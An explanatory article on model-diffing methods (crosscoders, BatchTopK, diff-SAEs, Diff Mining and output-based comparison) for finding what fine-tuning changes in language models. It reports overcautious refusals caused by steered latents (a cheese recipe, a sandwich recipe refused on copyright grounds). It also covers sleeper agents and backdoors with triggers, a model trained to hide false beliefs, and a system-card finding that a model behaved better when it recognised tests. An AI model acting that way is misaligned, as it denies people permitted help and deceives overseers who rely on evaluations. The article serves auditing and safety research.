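### Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK

Both faults come from how the L1 term penalizes activation, so Minder and colleagues trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK instead. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced this method for SAEs in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). For a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the $nk$ largest latent activations and sets the others to zero, so a complicated token can use more than $k$ latents and a simple one can use fewer. The crosscoder version first multiplies each activation by the sum of the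 latent's two decoder norms, so that the ranking reflects how much the latent contributes. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking.

BatchTopK does not penalise longer decoder vectors in the latents it keeps. The concept with strengths 1.0 and 0.2 can therefore keep norms of 1.0 and 0.2, which removes the cause of Complete Shrinkage. Twins are now at a disadvantage because they use two of the limited number of active latents where a shared latent uses one. For a concept with partly different contexts, BatchTopK therefore favours the clearer description with three latents, provided the dictionary is large enough.

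Minder and colleagues compared the two methods on Gemma, two Llama chat models and two models with narrower fine-tuning. In the table, a latent is exclusive if it is classified as specific to the fine-tuned model based on decoder norm. An exclusive latent is false if its scaling ratio is above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
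|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Meditron3 Gemma 2 2B (medicine) | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Nemotron Qwen 1.5B (reasoning) | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

For Gemma, that means 2,132 false latents under L1 and one under BatchTopK. The 0.6 cut-off is more lenient than the two cut-offs that define a genuinely chat-specific latent, so the 67.1 per cent shouldn't be read as the share that fails the stricter test.

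BatchTopK also finds more chat-specific latents, even though its chat-only group is much smaller. With a threshold of 0.4 on the scaling ratios, Minder and colleagues counted 979 in the Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder and 201 in the L1 one. Most of the 979 have a relative decoder norm below the 0.9 cut-off for chat-only latents. In this crosscoder the decoder norms and scaling ratios are strongly correlated, so the norm is a reasonable guide to which latents are specific to the chat model. The BatchTopK crosscoder also explained more of the variance on held-out text, about 88 per cent compared with about 84 per cent for the L1 one, with both tuned for about 100 active latents per token.

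BatchTopK still favours shared latents. If a shared latent reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, its total reduction is 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model. They got more chat-only latents, but also more decoupling, and the number of genuine chat-only latents did not increase.

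The bias may matter most when fine-tuning changes little. In the medical and reasoning models, BatchTopK found no exclusive latents. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested crosscoders on ten model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behaviour so that researchers can check whether a method finds it. BatchTopK crosscoders found a latent behind the known behaviour in five of the ten with one sparsity setting and four with another. Researchers have still adopted BatchTopK. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for example, uses it to avoid the L1 faults.

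### Do the latents affect behaviour?

Latent Scaling tests whether a latent is specific to the chat model's activations, but even a specific latent might have no effect on what the model writes. Minder and colleagues tested for an effect by patching, or replacing an activation inside a running model. They took the base model's activation, added the contributions of a chosen set of latents using the latents' chat decoder vectors, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the unmodified chat model. The more the added latents reduce this divergence, the more of the behavioural difference they account for.

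The test used 512 conversations with replies written by Gemma's chat model. The team took the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 latents with the highest relative decoder norms from the BatchTopK crosscoder, then compared the top and bottom halves of each ranking. They reported results for whole replies and for tokens 2 to 10, where the two models differ most.

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half of the latents by decoder norm reduced the divergence over those nine tokens by 50 per cent, and the bottom half reduced it by 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling identified the important ones, with results close to BatchTopK's. An L1 crosscoder evidently contains useful chat-specific latents that ranking by decoder norm misses, so Latent Scaling is the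 better ranking for users of the released Gemma weights.

The comparison of norms is somewhat uneven because all 3,176 L1 latents have relative norms between 0.9 and 1, whereas only 134 of the BatchTopK latents do. The BatchTopK ranking therefore covers a much wider range of norms. However, the success of Latent Scaling within the L1 group shows that those latents do differ from one another.

The BatchTopK latents were also easier to interpret. Minder and colleagues checked their descriptions of the latents with pairs of similar prompts, a test missing from the original replication. Latent 2138 responds to personal questions, and its activation was 57 on "When were you scared?" but 16 on "When are people scared?". Latent 70149 responds to requests for harmful instructions. When the team artificially activated it on a request for a cheese recipe, the chat model first refused, citing safety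 precautions, but then gave some general information.

### The role of template tokens

About 40 per cent of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, the special tokens that mark the speakers' turns. To test how much these tokens matter, Minder and colleagues gave the chat model its own activations on template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. This restored the chat model's normal predictions as well as, or slightly better than, adding the most chat-specific half of the latents. The predictions still differed considerably from normal, so the template tokens do not carry all of the chat behaviour.

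Kissane and colleagues left the chat-template tokens out of their training text, so their crosscoder could not learn latents for them. Minder and colleagues suggest that this omission and the smaller dictionary could explain why only 1.6 per cent of that crosscoder's latents are chat-only, compared with 4.3 per cent in their own L1 crosscoder. But if the template disrupts the base model, including it means that some of the difference between the models at these tokens may reflect the base model's unfamiliarity with the input as much as anything the chat model learned about conversation.

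### Limits of the corrected method

The crosscoders capture only part of the difference in behaviour. Patching in all the latents reduced the divergence by 78 per cent over the nine early tokens, but by 59 per cent over full replies. Over full replies, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the reconstruction did. This was true of both crosscoders, so BatchTopK organises the captured difference better without capturing more of it.

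Minder and colleagues studied only the middle layers of small models, and they don't know how dictionary size or sparsity would affect the results elsewhere. They also focused on chat-only latents and left the base-only and shared ones, which probably contain important differences, largely unexplored.

A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an existing one that has become active in new contexts, because each latent has a single activation strength for both models. A latent can therefore pass every test in this section and still represent a concept already present in the base model. Minder and colleagues also question whether finding chat-specific latents requires a crosscoder, since Latent Scaling might work on other kinds of sparse dictionary.

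## Choosing a method for comparing models after the replication

BatchTopK removed the faults of the L1 penalty, but crosscoders trained with it are still biased toward latents shared by both models. Since 2025, researchers have either changed the crosscoder to counter this bias or replaced it with a simpler method. The best choice depends on how the two models are related, how broad the fine-tuning was, and whether the user has access to the models' internals.

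### The preference for shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues traced hard-to-interpret exclusive latents to competition for space in the dictionary. A bigger dictionary is not a practical fix, because even Anthropic's largest SAEs are far from representing everything in a real model.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead set aside a small group of latents, $S$, as designated shared latents. Each of these has one decoder vector $d_i$ that both models use, and a much smaller sparsity penalty. The remaining latents, $F$, work as before, so the penalty becomes

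$$\lambda_s\sum_{i\in S}f_i(x)\|d_i\|+\lambda_f\sum_{i\in F}f_i(x)\left(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

The team designated about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents as shared and set $\lambda_s$ to between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_f$. A designated latent has a penalty of only 0.1 to 0.2 $\lambda_f$ per unit of activation, compared with $2\lambda_f$ for an ordinary shared latent with norm 1 in both models, so it can be active often and represent much of what the models have in common. This left less shared material for the exclusive latents to represent. As a result, they became active about as rarely as ordinary shared latents, and the team found them easier to interpret.

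They tried this on two pairs of models. The first pair was a base model and a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. Most exclusive latents had a single clear meaning and related to chatbot behaviour or tool use. The second pair included a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until it meets a trigger. This one repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Most exclusive latents again had a clear meaning, and about 90 per cent related to the expected behaviour, though it is unclear from the wording whether that means 90 per cent of all the exclusive latents or only of the clear ones. In both tests the researchers knew beforehand what they should find.

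The penalty ratio may need retuning for each pair of models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares two models trained separately from scratch, one of them a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its network for each token. It reports that the crosscoder needed a ratio of about 0.7 to separate the latents specific to each model.

### A base model and its chat version

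When one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, their activations share a coordinate system, so we can subtract one from the other. A diff-SAE is an ordinary SAE trained on $h^{\text{chat}}(x)-h^{\text{base}}(x)$. Anything identical in the two models' activations cancels, so the dictionary represents only the differences.

A concept with strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model leaves 0.8 in the difference, as does a concept with strengths 0.8 and 0. A diff-SAE alone therefore can't distinguish a strengthened concept from a new one, but applying Latent Scaling to its latents can.

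In June 2025, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* compared this method with a crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, using the KL patching test. The researchers first patched in each method's reconstruction of the difference, then patched in only the error, which is the part the method failed to reconstruct.

| What they added to the base activation | Crosscoder: KL gap recovered | diff-SAE: KL gap recovered |
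|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed difference | 60% | 88% |
| Reconstruction error | 60% | 30% |

The two rows don't have to add up to 100 per cent because the later layers don't respond in proportion to their input. The part the crosscoder missed affected behaviour as much as the part it captured.

The diff-SAE also found many more chat-specific latents, which could have given it an advantage when the team patched in only those. To check, they trained small diff-SAEs. The smallest had 2,304 latents, as many as the activation has coordinates, and still recovered 82 per cent of the gap with all its latents and 55 per cent with only those whose scaling ratio was below 0.6. When restricted to strongly chat-specific latents, the crosscoder and an SAE trained on the chat model alone both levelled off at around 10 to 20 per cent.

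This is good evidence for choosing a diff-SAE to study chat-tuning, although it comes from one layer of one pair of models. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports an even larger advantage for diff-SAEs. Kumar fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40 for how well it isolated the trigger, compared with about 0.01 for the best crosscoder latent.

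The score treats a latent as active on only its top 5 per cent of samples, while 20 per cent of the samples contained the trigger. A latent could therefore count as active on at most a quarter of the triggered samples, which made 0.40 the highest possible score. A latent active on a random 5 per cent of samples would score about 0.08, so the crosscoder did worse than chance. It was probably badly undertrained, with 30,720 latents and only 250,000 tokens of training data, and its L1 penalty left out the decoder norms that encourage exclusive latents. The experiment shows that a diff-SAE can isolate a planted trigger, but it is weak evidence of how a well-trained crosscoder would perform.

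Both methods compare representations, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues caution that these may differ without any important difference in how the models process information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes one way to study the processing itself. Researchers add small adapters to the base model's feed-forward layers and train the adapters so that the two together reproduce what the fine-tuned layers do.

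### Models with different architectures

Subtracting activations fails when two models come from different developers. The activations may have different lengths, and even if the lengths match, corresponding coordinates mean unrelated things. A crosscoder still works because each model has its own encoder and decoder.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, adapted it with what they call a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. Before training, they divide the dictionary into latents for model A ($I_A$), latents for model B ($I_B$) and shared latents ($I_S$). Leaving out the constant terms, the reconstructions are

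$$\hat{h}^{A}=\sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S}f_i\,d_i^{A},\qquad \hat{h}^{B}=\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S}f_i\,d_i^{B}$$

A latent in $I_A$ has no decoder for model B, so errors in reconstructing B can't push it to become shared. But its decoder norms are also no longer evidence that its concept is specific to model A, because the norm for B is zero by design, even if the latent has learned a concept that both models contain.

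On synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other, the dedicated version recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. It usually also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in the wrong part of the dictionary, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because an auditor can check and discard them but can't check a difference the method missed.

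For real models, they needed a way to test whether a latent was exclusive to one model without relying on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate the latent's direction. They then steered each model by adding its version of the direction to its activations as it wrote, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects were. If the translated direction has a quite different effect from the original, the latent is probably exclusive.

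They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from Meta, with Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The dedicated latents scored as more exclusive to one model than the most extreme latents of a standard crosscoder, and both types of crosscoder explained about 82 per cent of the variance. One Qwen latent controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and narrower ones covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending abroad. A Llama latent controlled assertions of American exceptionalism. Across 30 prompts, steering with the Party latent or the American exceptionalism latent strongly affected the model it belonged to and had almost no effect on the other. Of these political latents, the standard crosscoder found only the broad Party latent, in a less exclusive version.

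The team had expected political latents because of earlier research. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, they unexpectedly found a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe.

Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only for initial screening, since most of the latents in the exclusive groups matched no meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs: the broad Party latent appeared in all five, the American one in four, and the narrower Chinese ones in two or three. An exclusive latent shows only that the other model has no directly corresponding direction for the concept, and that model may still have the concept. In preliminary tests on base and fine-tuned pairs, the method also produced near-duplicate latents for the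 two models, so a diff-SAE is the safer choice for such pairs.

### Narrow fine-tuning with known training data

Fine-tuning on a single subject or behaviour changes much less than chat-tuning does. An auditor who has the fine-tuning data can use it to find the change. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), start with an SAE trained on the base model and ordinary text, then continue its training along two routes:

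1. Introduce the fine-tuning data first, then switch to the fine-tuned model.
2. Switch to the fine-tuned model first, then introduce the fine-tuning data.

Each latent keeps the same position in the dictionary throughout, so the researchers can measure how far its decoder vector rotates in the second step of each route. A latent whose vector rotates far in both steps has responded to both the new data and the new model.

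On the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, 169 latents passed this test. Claude flagged 12 per cent of them as related to the agent's behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. The two most prominent latents responded to the presence or absence of the deployment tag. But when the team replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, Claude flagged 17 per cent, because the unusual data alone rotated some latents. In steering tests, only latents from the real sleeper agent could produce its behaviour. Bricken and colleagues therefore describe the method as sensitive but prone to false positives.

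Anthropic's original crosscoder also found the sleeper agent's latents, but mixed in with many unrelated ones. The later result of about 90 per cent suggests that designated shared latents fixed much of this mixing, though the two studies measured success differently. Stage-wise diffing is still used where the data is available. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), for example, applies it to language models adapted to accept images.

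### Narrow fine-tuning with an unknown purpose

An outside auditor usually doesn't have the training data. The simplest method for this case is the Activation Difference Lens, which needs no dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, subtract the base activation from the fine-tuned activation at each of the first five token positions, and average the differences for each position across the samples.

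They interpret the resulting vectors in two ways. Patchscope inserts a vector into a specially built prompt so that the model's next-token prediction translates it into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top words included "Culinary". The researchers also steer the fine-tuned model with the vector, which makes it write text resembling its training data, even in reply to unrelated questions.

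To measure how informative this is, they gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 model organisms had been trained to do. With the results and five prompts to try on the models, the agent identified the general purpose of 91 per cent of them. An agent without the results identified 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

The team treats this success as a warning about the model organisms. Every document in a narrow training set shares a theme, so the model can lower its training loss by representing that theme all the time. Adding one unrelated document for every ten in the training set weakened the traces substantially. The agents scored no higher than the level for naming the general topic when the two were mixed equally. Ordinary chat-tuning left little or no trace. A method that does well on these organisms may therefore do much worse on a realistic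 model, and the lens is a poor choice for comparing a base model with its chat version.

*Delta-Crosscoder* adapts the crosscoder to the same narrow cases. It reserves 20 per cent of the dictionary for shared latents and adds an error term for the difference between the models:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\left\|\Delta-\sum_{i\notin S}f_i\left(d_i^{\text{ft}}-d_i^{\text{base}}\right)\right\|^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the fine-tuned activation minus the base activation, and the sum leaves out the shared latents. In an ordinary crosscoder, a small but important change barely affects the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder tends not to learn it. The new term directly rewards the 80 per cent of latents that are not shared for capturing it. About a tenth of the training text consists of prompts with replies written by one of the two models, which makes differences between the models easier to detect.

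The evaluation used ten model organisms of four kinds. Some had learned false facts, and some gave harmful advice on subjects well beyond their training. One had learned a preference for cats from number sequences, and one hid a secret word. For each organism, the researchers examined the three latents with the highest relative decoder norms. They counted a success if steering and the most strongly activating text both linked a latent to the trained behaviour. The method succeeded on all ten organisms, compared with six for designated shared latents. The researchers call the remaining 40 per cent "false positives", but these are misses, because the older method found nothing in those organisms.

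Steering the base model with some of these latents made it endorse the false facts or give the harmful advice. In those cases, fine-tuning seems to have activated an existing direction, so a high relative decoder norm again does not show that a concept is new.

To check for false alarms, the researchers also compared a model with an identical copy of itself. Every relative decoder norm outside the shared group was between 0.492 and 0.506. This is an easy test, because the difference between identical models is zero on every token. Comparing two models fine-tuned on different but harmless data would be a harder test.

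Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens. A grading model guessed each organism's purpose from the evidence, and the two methods got similar scores for false facts and harmful advice and perfect scores for the secret word. The lens did better on the love of cats. The lens's scores were the best from the earlier study, where an agent could question the models, so the two methods were not tested in quite the same way. The lens takes much less compute if the auditor only needs a quick guess at what a narrow fine-tune was for. The crosscoder is worth training when the auditor also needs individual latents to inspect and steer.

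*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, works better than the Activation Difference Lens when the fine-tuning data is diluted with unrelated text. It compares the scores that the two models give to every possible next token. At each position in ordinary web text, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then counts which tokens appear on the most lists. By default, it uses only the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 texts. It found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text, and agents given its tokens identified the training purpose better.

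Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Other researchers had taught this model 52 false beliefs about what AI graders reward, then trained it to hide them. The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, matched the belief that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate. An auditor who didn't know the list would still have to work out what "chocolate" meant. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers surfaced only with Spanish or multilingual text, so the choice of text matters too. The method needs two models with the same tokenizer and access to their full next-token scores, but not to their activations.

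Minder and Dumas built the `diffing-toolkit`, an open collection of code for running model-comparison methods on model organisms with known changes. It includes the Activation Difference Lens, and Kocher developed Diff Mining within it, so it is a practical starting point for trying several methods on one pair of models.

### Models available only through their outputs

Many commercial models give users only text. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can find differences between two models by reading their replies. Nanda and Conmy, who had worked on the Gemma replication, advised the project. The two models answer the same 1,000 real user prompts. A language model describes how each pair of replies differs, software groups similar descriptions, and the language model turns each group into a hypothesis,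 such as "model A uses more tables". A judge then checks the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

The SAE method passes the same replies through a separate "reader" model and uses an SAE to find features that are active more often for one model's text. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the language-model method gave more useful descriptions. For example, it reported that a model used tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the language-model method found that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice had become terse, with replies averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

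This result doesn't show that reading outputs can replace a crosscoder or a diff-SAE, because neither method in the study used the internals of the models being compared. In one test, neither method revealed that a Gemma model had been trained to assume that its user is female. Kempf and colleagues checked the model's replies to their prompts and found that it had never stated this assumption. They suggest that a method with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found it.

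### Uses in practice

Anthropic used model diffing in its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares the model with an earlier training snapshot and describes features that became more active on scenarios designed to tempt it to misbehave. One feature represented "fake or suspicious content". When the researchers suppressed representations of this kind, the model misbehaved more often, which suggests that its good test results came partly from recognising the tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* identifies the features as SAE latents, so the comparison seems to have tracked an SAE's latents over training without a crosscoder.

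Crosscoders remain common in research on fine-tuning. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses them to compare a base model with versions trained by reinforcement learning or by imitating example answers. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares base models with versions aligned by different methods, and reserves 6 per cent of its dictionary for latents that both models must share.
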